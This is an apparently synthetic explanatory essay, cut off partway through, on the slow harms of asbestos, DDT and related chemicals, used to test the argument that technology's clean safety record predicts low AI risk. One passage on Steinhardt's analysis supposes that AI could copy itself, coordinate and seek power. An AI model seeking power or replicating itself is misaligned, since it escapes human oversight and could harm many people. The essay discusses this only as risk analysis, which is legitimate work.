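# DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS: slow harms of industrial chemistry and the argument from technology's safety record

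## The clean-record argument and what counts as a slow harm

Industry spread DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS around the world during the twentieth century. DDT is an insecticide that armies and farmers began using in the 1940s, and it becomes more concentrated as it passes from prey to predator. PCBs are oily liquids that manufacturers sealed into electrical transformers and capacitors as insulation, and they kept leaking long after production stopped. Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that builders and shipyards used for fireproofing, and people who breathe in the fibers can develop cancer decades later. PFAS are thousands of fluorine-based chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and some of their makers had evidence of harm years before the public did. Governments restricted all four decades after the first warnings.

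Asbestos fits the label "industrial chemistry" only loosely, because it is mined, while the other three were synthesized by chemists. It spread around the world through trade, as cargo and building material, whereas DDT and PCBs also traveled on wind and water.

The clean-record argument is that a new technology is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because earlier technologies have not caused one. These histories bear on that argument, which often comes up in debates over artificial intelligence. Much of its appeal is that anyone can make it without a theory of how the new technology works.

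### The premises, and three strengths of the claim

Spelled out, the argument needs more than its defenders usually state:

1. People have developed a great many technologies.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. If one had, or were about to, we would know by now.
4. The new technology resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter for risk.
5. So the new technology is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

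Disputes about AI mostly concern premise 4, but the chemical cases challenge premise 3, which people seldom state. How serious the challenge is depends on what "catastrophe" means in premise 2. Different meanings give three versions of the argument, which vary in strength.

The most cautious version of the clean-record argument claims only that no technology has caused human extinction. This is true, and it could hardly be otherwise, since nobody would be left to record a counterexample. The claim still carries some information, because if inventions regularly came close to killing everyone, the survivors would have a long list of near misses. But it is compatible with any amount of damage short of extinction, so nothing in the history of DDT or asbestos contradicts it.

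A bolder claim is that no technology has caused sudden mass death. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a careful version in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023). He gathered lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. Every event that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade was a war, a famine or an epidemic. Steinhardt writes that "many technologies have been developed throughout history and none has caused a catastrophe" in this sense, and infers that the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above its historical level.

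Steinhardt's selection criteria limit what the list can show about chemicals. Steinhardt considered technological disasters but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller. The strict list includes only events that lasted less than ten years, so it would omit a substance that killed people steadily over half a century, however many it killed. Steinhardt leaves open whether technological catastrophes are becoming more common while still too small to appear in the data.

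The word "caused" is also imprecise. Many of the catastrophes had several causes, as Steinhardt points out, and a technology can be one of them even if the event isn't named after it. Commenters on the community website MetaFilter raised this point in a thread about the essay, *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023). One doubted that the disasters since the mid-nineteenth century were independent of the industrial revolution. Another pointed to railways, which allowed governments to move troops into a starving region and food out of it. The commenters gave no data, and Steinhardt's statement still holds if it concerns only direct causes. But classifying all the deaths in a disaster as famine deaths can hide a technology's contribution to them.

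The boldest claim is that although technologies do harm, people notice the harm and fix it in time. Its best example is the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments later phased out the gases under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. IGSD, an environmental policy institute, regards the treaty as proof that people can organize to protect the global commons.

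The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) come close to this position, with reservations, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that the key to dealing with past technological harms has been resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported security holes, test software automatically and patch it faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that the transition was neither smooth nor painless, that teenagers could for a while bring down major websites, and that earlier government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. They also say that societies must plan and pay for resilience.

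The example works because the harm was easy to see. A worm disables computers within hours or days, their owners notice, and an engineer can take the program apart to find the security hole it used. To repair damage this way, someone has to notice it, trace it to a source and still have time to act. Each of these is harder when the harm takes thirty years to appear, so a good record with worms is weak evidence about how people will handle slow harms.

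### Reference classes and the quarrel over them

All three strengths rest on an ordinary method of forecasting. To estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year, an insurer calculates the share of similar houses that burned in earlier years. The similar houses are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the risk of a new one. The share that burned is the base rate. Steinhardt notes that most competitive forecasters start this way because a vivid story about the future is usually too specific to be probable.

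The word "similar" is ambiguous because any technology belongs to many classes, and the base rate can range from very low to very high depending on which class the forecaster picks. One candidate for AI is the class of general-purpose technologies, those used across most of the economy, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) recounts that Narayanan and Kapoor placed AI in this class in 2025, alongside electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson accepts much of their economic reasoning but disagrees with them about safety. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson's objection is that every general-purpose technology brings new risks that earlier patterns do little to predict, and that AI's risks can be unknown even to its developers.

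Others start from biology. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) includes a class of newly capable species, with figures such as the share of large animals that died out shortly after humans arrived. One side can therefore cite the major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and get a base rate of zero. The other can cite the succession of human ancestors, in which more intelligent newcomers outlasted their predecessors, and get a base rate near 100 percent. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference-class tennis," and some of them conclude that the only sensible course is to stop arguing this way. Freitas Groff instead combined the classes in a weighted average, giving the less credible ones less weight. This is more orderly than insisting on a favorite class, but Freitas Groff set some of the weights by intuition, so much of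 the disagreement becomes one about the weights.

Steinhardt, whose essay supplies the clean record, responds to it differently, by asking what the causes of past catastrophes had in common. They were mostly natural events that were large to begin with, organisms that copied themselves and met no prepared defenses, or groups of people who coordinated to seize land, resources or power. The more a new technology shares such properties, the more concern it deserves. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate in very large groups. It may also seek power, and it could cause political unrest by displacing workers. Steinhardt counts the clean record of other technologies as a reason to lower the estimate of AI's risk. But almost none of those technologies could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate, and Steinhardt expects AI to raise the rate of catastrophes overall.

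This seems better than picking a class and defending it, because it takes the details of a technology into account. But it is also limited by the list it relies on. A forecaster who studies wars, famines and epidemics will learn what drives them, but may learn little about damage that builds up in soil, fat or lung tissue over a working lifetime.

Critics of the clean-record argument usually cite ozone depletion, leaded fuel and climate change, because each involved useful, everyday products, harmed people far beyond their users and is well documented. A defender can dismiss three famous cases as exceptions, so a fair test needs a wider sample that includes substances whose harms were less visible or less global.

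### What makes a harm slow

A slow harm is delayed, persistent damage that builds up over years or decades, affects many victims, and is hard to trace to its cause in any single case.

Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of the damage. Its main danger is that use can keep growing in the meantime. Suppose a disease takes thirty years to appear and use of the substance doubles every ten. The cases doctors see in year thirty come from exposures in year zero, when use was one eighth as high. Even a perfect count of the sick would badly understate the number of cases that later exposures will cause.

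Persistence is resistance to breakdown, in the environment or in the body. Scientists measure it by half-life, the time it takes for half of a substance to disappear. After three half-lives, an eighth remains. A persistent substance can keep doing damage after everyone stops using it. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, identify persistence as the most important property in planet-wide chemical threats, partly because a chemical that lasts has time to travel.

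Spread means that the damage reaches a large number of people or animals, often far from the source. The chemicals fit poorly with Steinhardt's account of the drivers. Steinhardt reasons that a cause of global damage must either start at global scale or have some means of reaching it, and names self-replication and coordination as those means. DDT and PCBs cannot copy themselves, and the companies that sold them did not plan to contaminate the Arctic, but researchers found such compounds there. Mass production, ordinary commerce and slow breakdown were enough to spread them. The contamination was a by-product of what the chemical industry and its customers were coordinating to do, so attributing it to "coordination" would stretch the term.

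The fourth property, untraceable individual causation, does the most to keep a slow harm from being discovered. Suppose that 100 people in every 100,000 would develop a certain cancer without exposure to some chemical, and that exposure raises the number to 120. A large enough study can detect the 20 extra cases, but no doctor can tell which of the 120 patients they are. On the simplest assumptions, there is a one-in-six chance that the chemical caused any given patient's illness, which is too low for most patients to suspect it and far too low to prove it in court. Some illnesses are easier to trace. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is so rare without asbestos exposure that a single case points strongly to asbestos, though often not to a particular employer or product.

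Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, describe much the same combination in "novel entities," their field's term for chemicals and materials that people have newly made or released in large amounts. Such substances may circulate worldwide long before anyone detects them or attributes any damage to them. Their effects may appear after long delays and far from the source, and may be practically irreversible. This describes what can happen across an enormous and mostly unstudied group of substances, without estimating how often it does.

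An acute disaster is easier to recognize and trace to its source. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city at night and killed thousands of people, many of them within hours. Some of the harm was slow, since survivors suffered from damaged lungs and eyes for decades. But the victims, the place and the company were known by morning, without anyone having to run a study. The same chemical industry can produce both kinds of harm, and a country that has become good at preventing explosions and leaks may have learned little about slow harms.

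How slowly a harm unfolds does not indicate how bad the final result will be. *Things usually end slowly*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinctions and collapses of civilizations have usually taken a very long time, and that anyone who expects a fast end needs strong reasons. It adds the caveat that these may be the wrong comparisons for modern threats. Steinhardt's own study of extinctions sketches an explanation for the loss of many large mammals in which human hunting pushed birth rates below death rates and the species dwindled over several millennia. A rule that a catastrophe must run its course within ten years would exclude that loss, even though entire species died out.

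### When a chemical threatens the whole planet

Most slow harms are nowhere near planetary in scale, and environmental scientists have a separate, stricter test for the ones that might be. The test grew out of a 2009 proposal by Johan Rockström and colleagues for planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure within which the Earth system stays hospitable. Chemical pollution was on the original list, but without a numerical limit. It was listed partly because it could affect the development of people and other organisms everywhere, and partly because it could act as a "slow variable" that shifts other boundaries, according to *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (Cousins, Johansson and colleagues, 2022).

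Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there is no single boundary for chemical pollution and that many separate ones probably exist. They proposed three conditions that a chemical must meet at the same time to pose such a threat. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, give them in this form:

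1. The chemical has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth-system process.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem on a global scale.
3. The effect is not readily reversible.

All three conditions have to hold, because if any one fails, people can still prevent or limit the harm. If they know the effect beforehand, they can keep the chemical off the market. If the effect shows up first in one lake or one town, they can stop using the chemical before the harm spreads. If the effect reverses quickly, they can stop late and recover. The second condition describes a failure to notice the harm and the third a failure to fix it, contrary to the claim that people notice technological harms and fix them in time.

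Scheringer and colleagues judge that CFCs meet all three. The stability that chemists valued in these gases lets them survive the lower atmosphere and rise to the ozone layer. Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, quote the fuller wording that Persson and colleagues gave the second condition in 2013, which also covers a chemical whose impacts, at the time of discovery, are not yet global but "inevitably will be." This wording matters for CFCs because Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, before the damage was plain, and scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica only in 1985. When a long-lived gas is already in the air everywhere, even a warning that precedes the damage can be too late to prevent all of it.

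The first condition has become easier to meet, which matters for PFAS. The 2014 version requires disruption of a vital Earth-system process. Scheringer and colleagues restate it so that an effect on human or ecological health is enough, and they regard PFAS as meeting it. Arp and colleagues treat the condition as met for TFA, a very persistent PFAS that collects in water and soil, partly because concentrations could exceed safety thresholds and partly because TFA may have effects that nobody has yet looked for. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they fall well short of evidence that TFA is disrupting an Earth-system process the way CFCs disrupted the ozone layer. When a paper uses the phrase "planetary boundary threat", it helps to check which version of the condition it applies. Asbestos fails the original test because it kills people who inhale it but disrupts no known Earth-system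 process. Doctors also found its effects among factory workers, without having to wait for a global problem.

The first condition is also the hardest for a regulator to apply in advance, because it requires searching for an effect that nobody knows about. MacLeod and colleagues concluded that the most effective available strategy was to rank chemicals mainly by exposure, meaning how they would come to be present in the environment, and to monitor the natural processes they might disturb. A chemical can therefore rank high on such a list before anyone knows of any harm it causes.

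## Asbestos: disease that appears decades after exposure

The first victims of asbestos worked together in the same mills and factories, where doctors and inspectors could examine them. A British factory inspector warned of the danger in 1898, but Britain did not ban the material until 1999. The long delay between exposure and disease explains much of why the ban took so long.

### How the fibers cause disease

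Industry has used three main types of asbestos. Chrysotile (white asbestos) is the main one still in use. Crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) are amphiboles, a group whose fibers stay in the lungs longer than chrysotile's. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, a fiber just thick enough to see is a bundle of about 2 million finer ones. Cutting or rubbing asbestos releases these fine fibers into the air, and people breathe them in.

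Immune cells called macrophages normally engulf inhaled dust and carry it away. They cannot fully enclose a long, thin asbestos fiber, so they keep releasing substances that inflame the tissue around it and damage DNA. In asbestosis, scar tissue replaces elastic lung tissue over the years, and the person becomes short of breath. The same long-term irritation can cause lung cancer. Some fibers also reach the thin lining of the chest or abdomen, where they can cause mesothelioma, which usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

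Most cases of asbestosis and lung cancer follow ten or more years of exposure, but a few months can cause mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg put the average time from first exposure to disease at 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 years for mesothelioma.

The usual explanation for the long delay is that a cell must go through several rare changes before it becomes cancerous. If asbestos causes an early change, the later ones still have to happen, each with a small chance in any year. The chance that some cell has gone through all of them therefore starts near zero and then rises steeply.

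Evidence for this account comes from *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982), which analyzed deaths among 17,800 North American insulation workers between 1967 and 1979 and counted 236 mesotheliomas in workers up to age 80. The death rate from mesothelioma depended on the years since first exposure, and age at first exposure made little or no difference. This is evidence against the explanation that the disease appears late because older bodies lose their resistance to cancer. Starting young was still far more dangerous, because it left more years for the disease to develop. The paper estimated that about 15 percent of men who started this work at 20 would die of mesothelioma before they were 80, compared with 3 percent of those who started at 40.

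The extra risk of lung cancer, by contrast, can rise sharply within about ten years of intense exposure in middle age, which led Peto and colleagues to conclude that asbestos acts on a later stage of that disease. Asbestos also multiplies the lung cancer risk from smoking. In a 1979 study that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold.

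### The arithmetic of the delay

The standard model of mesothelioma comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Exposure to Amosite-Containing Ceiling Boards in a Public School in Switzerland* gives this form of it for people whose exposure ended more than ten years ago:

I = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

I is the yearly death rate, f is the number of fibers per milliliter of air, d is the length of exposure in years, and t is the number of years since exposure began. K is a constant that depends on the type of fiber. The model sets the rate at zero for the first ten years. For people whose exposure continues, or ended less than ten years ago, the second cubed term is omitted.

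Suppose that 10,000 people work for one year in air with 10 amosite fibers per milliliter, five times the limit that Britain set for factories in 1969. The Swiss study uses a K of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ for amosite, which gives these results:

| Years since exposure began | Mesothelioma deaths per year | Total deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 29 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 |
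| 50 | 18 | 240 |

The later totals are too high because the table leaves out other causes of death, which would kill many of the workers before year 50. The shape of the curve matters more here. The yearly rate is nearly ten times as high at year 40 as at year 20. After a brief exposure the two cubes almost cancel, so the rate grows roughly with the square of (t − 10), which is nine times as large at year 40 as at year 20. For people who breathe the dust throughout, the full cube applies and the rate rises 27-fold over the same period.

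An observer who checked on these workers at year 15 would have had about a 70 percent chance of finding no mesothelioma deaths. Doubling the size of the study would have lowered that chance only to about 50 percent. A careful and honest observer could therefore have reported a clean record for a group in which more than two hundred people would later die of the disease.

Doctors reported the first mesothelioma among former workers at the Wittenoom crocidolite mine in Western Australia in November 1960 and the second in October 1969, according to *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*. The company closed the mine in 1966, when only one case had been reported. By the end of 2008, 316 men and 13 women who had worked there had developed the disease. The shortest time from first exposure to diagnosis was 12 years and 9 months, and the average was 35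 years. That average will rise as more of the survivors fall ill.

The model is an approximation, though knowing its limits would not have helped the observer at year 15. Peto and colleagues first fitted their data with time raised to the power 3.2 and no lag, then found that squaring time after a ten-year lag fitted the early years better. A fixed lag is a strong assumption, but *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods* reports that lags of zero and fifteen years both fitted much worse than ten. The curve is less certain at long times since exposure, and *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* cites a large study in which the rate of mesothelioma in the chest lining seemed to level off after 40 to 45 years.

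### What investigators found, and when

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades under observation for their danger to health. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Deane also saw that the harm would be hard to prove, because every unhealthy trade has some long-serving workers who seem to thrive in it. Only reliable comparisons of death rates could show what had happened to the others, and nobody was collecting those statistics for asbestos factories.

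A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The patient said that of the ten people working in the carding room when he started, only he was still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the patient's account of the nine deaths. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

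The first proper survey came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 British asbestos workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. They found no cases among those with less than four years in the job. For those with twenty years or more, Gee and Greenberg put the share at 66 percent, while Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018) puts it at four-fifths. The disease was probably more common than the survey showed, because Merewether and Price examined only people still at work and so missed those who had left because they were ill.

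The government responded in 1931 with rules on dust, medical checks and compensation. Workers in one factory could now see the clock on the wall. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and officials brought just two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules did not protect the builders and insulation workers who used the finished products, often in worse dust.

Case reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers began to appear in the 1930s, and Germany made workers with the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. The British asbestos company Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among workers at its Rochdale factory. He found that men with at least twenty years' exposure had about ten times the general population's risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

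Doll's finding did not settle whether the 1931 rules had made the factory safe, because few people had yet worked under the new conditions for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear. By the time they had, the factory would be cleaner again and the same question would arise about the newer conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna." Murray had overlooked it in 1906. In 1964 researchers presented a new study of the Rochdale workers and suggested that the special dangers of the trade might have been "completely eliminated."

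The link to mesothelioma took longer to establish. In South Africa, a local doctor named Sleggs noticed a cluster of these very rare tumors around the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They toured the mining districts, asked families and colleagues about the patients' lives, and traced 45 of 47 cases to asbestos. They published their findings in 1960. Many of the patients had never worked with asbestos, and some had played on the waste dumps as children. The study had no comparison group, but that matters less when a cancer is so rare.

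Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, collected data on disease among people who used asbestos products. A manufacturer refused him access to its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. Of 392 men with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. The excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, so a shorter study of the same men could have missed it. By 1964, when Selikoff published, most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. Later experiments on rats supported this conclusion. Berry and Wagner (1969) report in *The application of a mathematical model describing the times of occurrence* that between 30 and 70 percent of the rats injected with asbestos developed mesothelioma, while none of those injected with salt water did.

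The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that there would be 52,600 asbestos victims in the country between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of them. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace and depends on forecasts, but it is plausible that a ban 28 years earlier would have spared many people.

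### Deaths after use fell

World use of asbestos peaked at about 4.7 million metric tons a year in 1980 and has since fallen by more than half, but deaths have not fallen with it. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, yet *Latest asbestos deaths and diseases, global, European and country data* (Takala, 2025) estimates slightly more deaths from exposure at work in the EU and Britain in 2023 (91,715) than in 2019 (90,730). In Britain, mesothelioma alone killed 2,257 people in 2024, 25 years after the ban.

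Sweden banned asbestos early, in 1982. Takala reports an estimated 1,129 asbestos deaths there in 2019 and 1,158 in 2023, with only weak signs that the trend is leveling off. *Global burden of lung cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that lung cancer from asbestos starts to decline about 25 years after a complete ban. The two findings may be compatible, because total deaths can keep rising in an aging population while the risk at any given age falls. People who renovate old buildings also still breathe fibers from asbestos installed before the ban.

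WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work, based on estimates for 2016. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause and country, attributes about 230,698 cancer deaths worldwide in 2023 to this exposure (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026, *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023*).

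Nobody counted most of these deaths one by one. Takala's breakdown of the 2023 figure has 25,664 deaths from mesothelioma and 195,542 from lung cancer, which has many other causes. Researchers estimate the number in three steps:

1. They take a country's death rate from mesothelioma, subtract the rate expected without exposure, and divide the result by the same excess in a heavily exposed group. This ratio stands in for how much asbestos the country's workers have breathed.
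2. They combine it with published estimates of how far asbestos raises the risk of each other cancer. If exposure multiplies a risk by five, for instance, it accounts for four-fifths of the cases among exposed people.
3. They apply the resulting share to all the deaths from that cancer.

The total therefore depends on the mesothelioma count, and many countries record the disease poorly. Takala considers the official figure too low, and uses a rival estimate of 36,400 occupational mesothelioma deaths to calculate about 271,000 deaths from all asbestos diseases, with a range of roughly 237,000 to 304,000. The official estimate has already risen a long way from the 100,000 deaths a year that the International Labour Organization gave in 2006, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025). Much of that increase probably reflects better estimation,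 so even the size of the harm became clear only long after the exposure that caused it.

### Bans, and the case for "controlled use"

The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges held that the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, as the law then required. They also objected that, when discounting the value of future lives saved, the EPA had counted from the date of exposure instead of the date of injury. The choice of date matters a great deal for asbestos because the diseases it causes appear decades after exposure. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death prevented 35 years from now counts for about a third of one prevented today.

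Congress later dropped the "least burdensome" test, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. Industry groups challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and several health organizations challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, the legal right to bring the case. The ban is therefore in force, but the court did not rule on whether it is sound. The ban also does not cover the asbestos already in buildings, which Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes as still unregulated.

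Mining continues elsewhere. Girardi and colleagues report that more than 70 countries now ban asbestos, and that Russia was the largest producer in 2023, followed by Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. Producers and their allies defend the trade by arguing for "controlled use", the idea that people can work with chrysotile at an acceptable risk if employers keep dust levels low.

Some evidence supports them. Chrysotile is less potent than the amphiboles, and mesothelioma is rare among chrysotile miners. *Comparison of various methodological approaches to model asbestos thresholds for mesothelioma* includes a version of the standard model that predicts no risk below a threshold of about 2 fibers per milliliter. Asbestos has also saved lives by preventing fires. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more people than it could possibly endanger.

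Peto and colleagues had already warned against being reassured by the findings on miners. Chrysotile factory workers did develop mesothelioma, possibly because processing makes the fibers finer, so a level of exposure that is safe in a mine may not be safe in a mill. By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, had concluded that all three main types of asbestos cause cancer and that no safe level of exposure is known. A threshold is hard to establish in any case, because it requires following large numbers of people with low exposure for decades. Such evidence is scarce because the disease takes so long to appear.

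The practical objection to controlled use seems stronger still, because an employer can control dust at a factory machine but nobody can supervise everyone who will later drill into a roof sheet or demolish a wall. A surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had inhaled blue asbestos as a student and trainee, from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital. When Canada challenged France's 1997 ban at the World Trade Organization, the judges rejected controlled use as an alternative, finding that nobody had demonstrated its effectiveness and that workers would still face a significant risk. Canada has since phased out asbestos.

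Some governments have blocked even a requirement to share information about chrysotile asbestos. The Rotterdam Convention obliges exporters of listed chemicals to obtain the importing country's informed consent, but listing a chemical does not ban it. The treaty's scientific committee has recommended adding chrysotile, but the decision must be unanimous. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam were among the countries that objected in 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. At another meeting, critics accused seven countries, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe, of blocking the listing, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* reports that a handful of governments stopped it again at the eighth conference. The twelfth, in 2025, also ended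 without agreement. The next is due in Panama City in April 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Russia and Kazakhstan, the two largest producers, can each veto the listing there.

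## DDT: concentration up the food chain, and the benefits on the other side

Investigators could find the victims of asbestos through factories, unions and mining towns, but DDT did its best-documented damage to wild birds, some of which lived on the open ocean far from any sprayed field. DDT also protected millions of people from typhus and malaria, and people still argue over whether restricting it caused more deaths than it prevented.

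### Why DDT builds up in animals

DDT barely dissolves in water. In 1969 the biologist Charles Wurster put its solubility at 1.2 parts per billion. But DDT dissolves easily in fat, and every living thing contains some fat or fatlike material, so it tends to move out of the water and into organisms. Although Wurster campaigned against the insecticide, this part of the chemistry is uncontroversial.

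Sunlight, alkaline conditions and animals' bodies turn DDT into a related compound, DDE. DDE is the most abundant DDT compound in the environment, according to *Problem Definition Studies on Potential Environmental Pollutants* (Burrows, Cogley and colleagues, 1979), a review for the US Army. Buckley's *Environmental Effects of DDT* reports that DDE was more persistent than DDT and in some ways more active. This contradicted toxicologists' general belief that the body makes a poison less harmful by breaking it down.

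Small organisms absorb DDT directly from water. In one experiment that Buckley cites, water fleas kept for three days in water with 80 parts per trillion of DDT ended up with 9 parts per million (ppm) in their tissues, 112,500 times the concentration in the water.

Biomagnification is the further rise in concentration at each step up a food chain. An animal burns or excretes most of what it eats but keeps much of the DDT. Stanford University's *DDT and Birds* gives the example of a ton of fish that becomes 200 pounds of seabirds. If the birds kept all the DDT, its concentration would rise tenfold.

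A simple model shows why persistence matters so much. The concentration in an animal levels off when it loses as much of the chemical each day as it takes in. At that point:

concentration in animal ÷ concentration in food = a × F × T / 0.693

Here a is the share of the chemical that the animal absorbs, F is the weight of food it eats per day as a share of its body weight, and T is the chemical's half-life in the body, in days. Buckley cites an experiment in which fish still had 73 percent of their DDT after 90 days on clean food, which implies a half-life of about 200 days. If such a fish eats 2 percent of its weight a day and absorbs four-fifths of the DDT, its DDT concentration will level off at about 4.6 times that of its food. If the half-life were one day, it would level off at about 2 percent of the concentration in the food. The model ignores growth, which dilutes the chemical.

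### From parts per trillion to parts per million

The classic field study, *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary* (Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson, 1967), measured DDT in the soil and many of the animals of a salt marsh on the south shore of Long Island, New York. The soil held an average of more than 13 pounds per acre. Concentrations in living things ranged from 0.04 ppm in plankton to about 1,900 times that, 75 ppm, in a ring-billed gull. Concentrations in birds were 10 to 100 times those in fish, and the highest approached those found in animals dying of DDT poisoning.

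Time's *Ecology* (1969) extended the chain down to the water, with these figures for Long Island Sound:

| Step | DDT (ppm) | Rise from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.000003 | |
| Zooplankton | 0.04 | 13,000 times |
| Small fish | 0.5 | 12.5 times |
| Larger fish | 2 | 4 times |
| Fish-eating birds | 25 | 12.5 times |

Time put the total increase at 10 million times, though its own numbers give about 8.3 million. Most of the increase comes from the first step, in which tiny organisms take DDT out of the water. The three feeding steps after it multiply the concentration by 625. The total is less certain than the figure for the feeding steps because it depends on a measurement of three parts per trillion. Burrows and colleagues warn that predictions made from such ratios can be wrong by a factor of ten.

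Even so, anyone who had tested only the water would have judged it safe. Wurster concluded that chemists have to analyze the animals living in water to monitor its quality.

Concentrations do not always rise at every step of the food chain. At Clear Lake, California, officials applied DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. The water initially contained 0.02 ppm, and Buckley gives 10 ppm for the plankton. Fat from predatory fish contained 2,690 ppm, but fat from grebes, which eat fish, contained less, at 2,134 ppm. By Wurster's account, the grebe colony nonetheless shrank from 1,000 pairs to 30 by 1960, and ten years after the last treatment the birds' fat still averaged 544 ppm.

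Storage in fat can also delay poisoning. Burrows and colleagues report that house sparrows with 800 ppm of DDT in their fat seemed healthy while they had enough to eat but died when food ran short. As the birds burned their fat, the DDT entered their blood and reached their brains. When American towns sprayed elm trees in the 1950s to stop Dutch elm disease, robins died after eating contaminated earthworms, and more died the following spring before anyone had sprayed again.

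Scientists were slow to accept how far DDT had spread. Buckley recounts that when chemists found it in shark liver in the late 1950s, they assumed someone had contaminated the sample. A second, carefully protected sample also contained DDT, so they supposed that sharks made it naturally, until they tested shark oil from before the DDT era and found none. They then suspected a local spill. They accepted that DDT was traveling long distances only after finding residues in sharks and other marine fish over a wide area.

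### How researchers linked thin eggshells to DDE

By the 1960s birds of prey were disappearing from parts of Europe and North America, and most had not died of acute poisoning. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967), the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported broken eggs in 3 of 109 peregrine falcon nests examined between 1904 and 1950 (about 3 percent), and in 47 of 168 examined between 1951 and 1966 (28 percent). Golden eagles and sparrowhawks showed similar increases in egg breakage.

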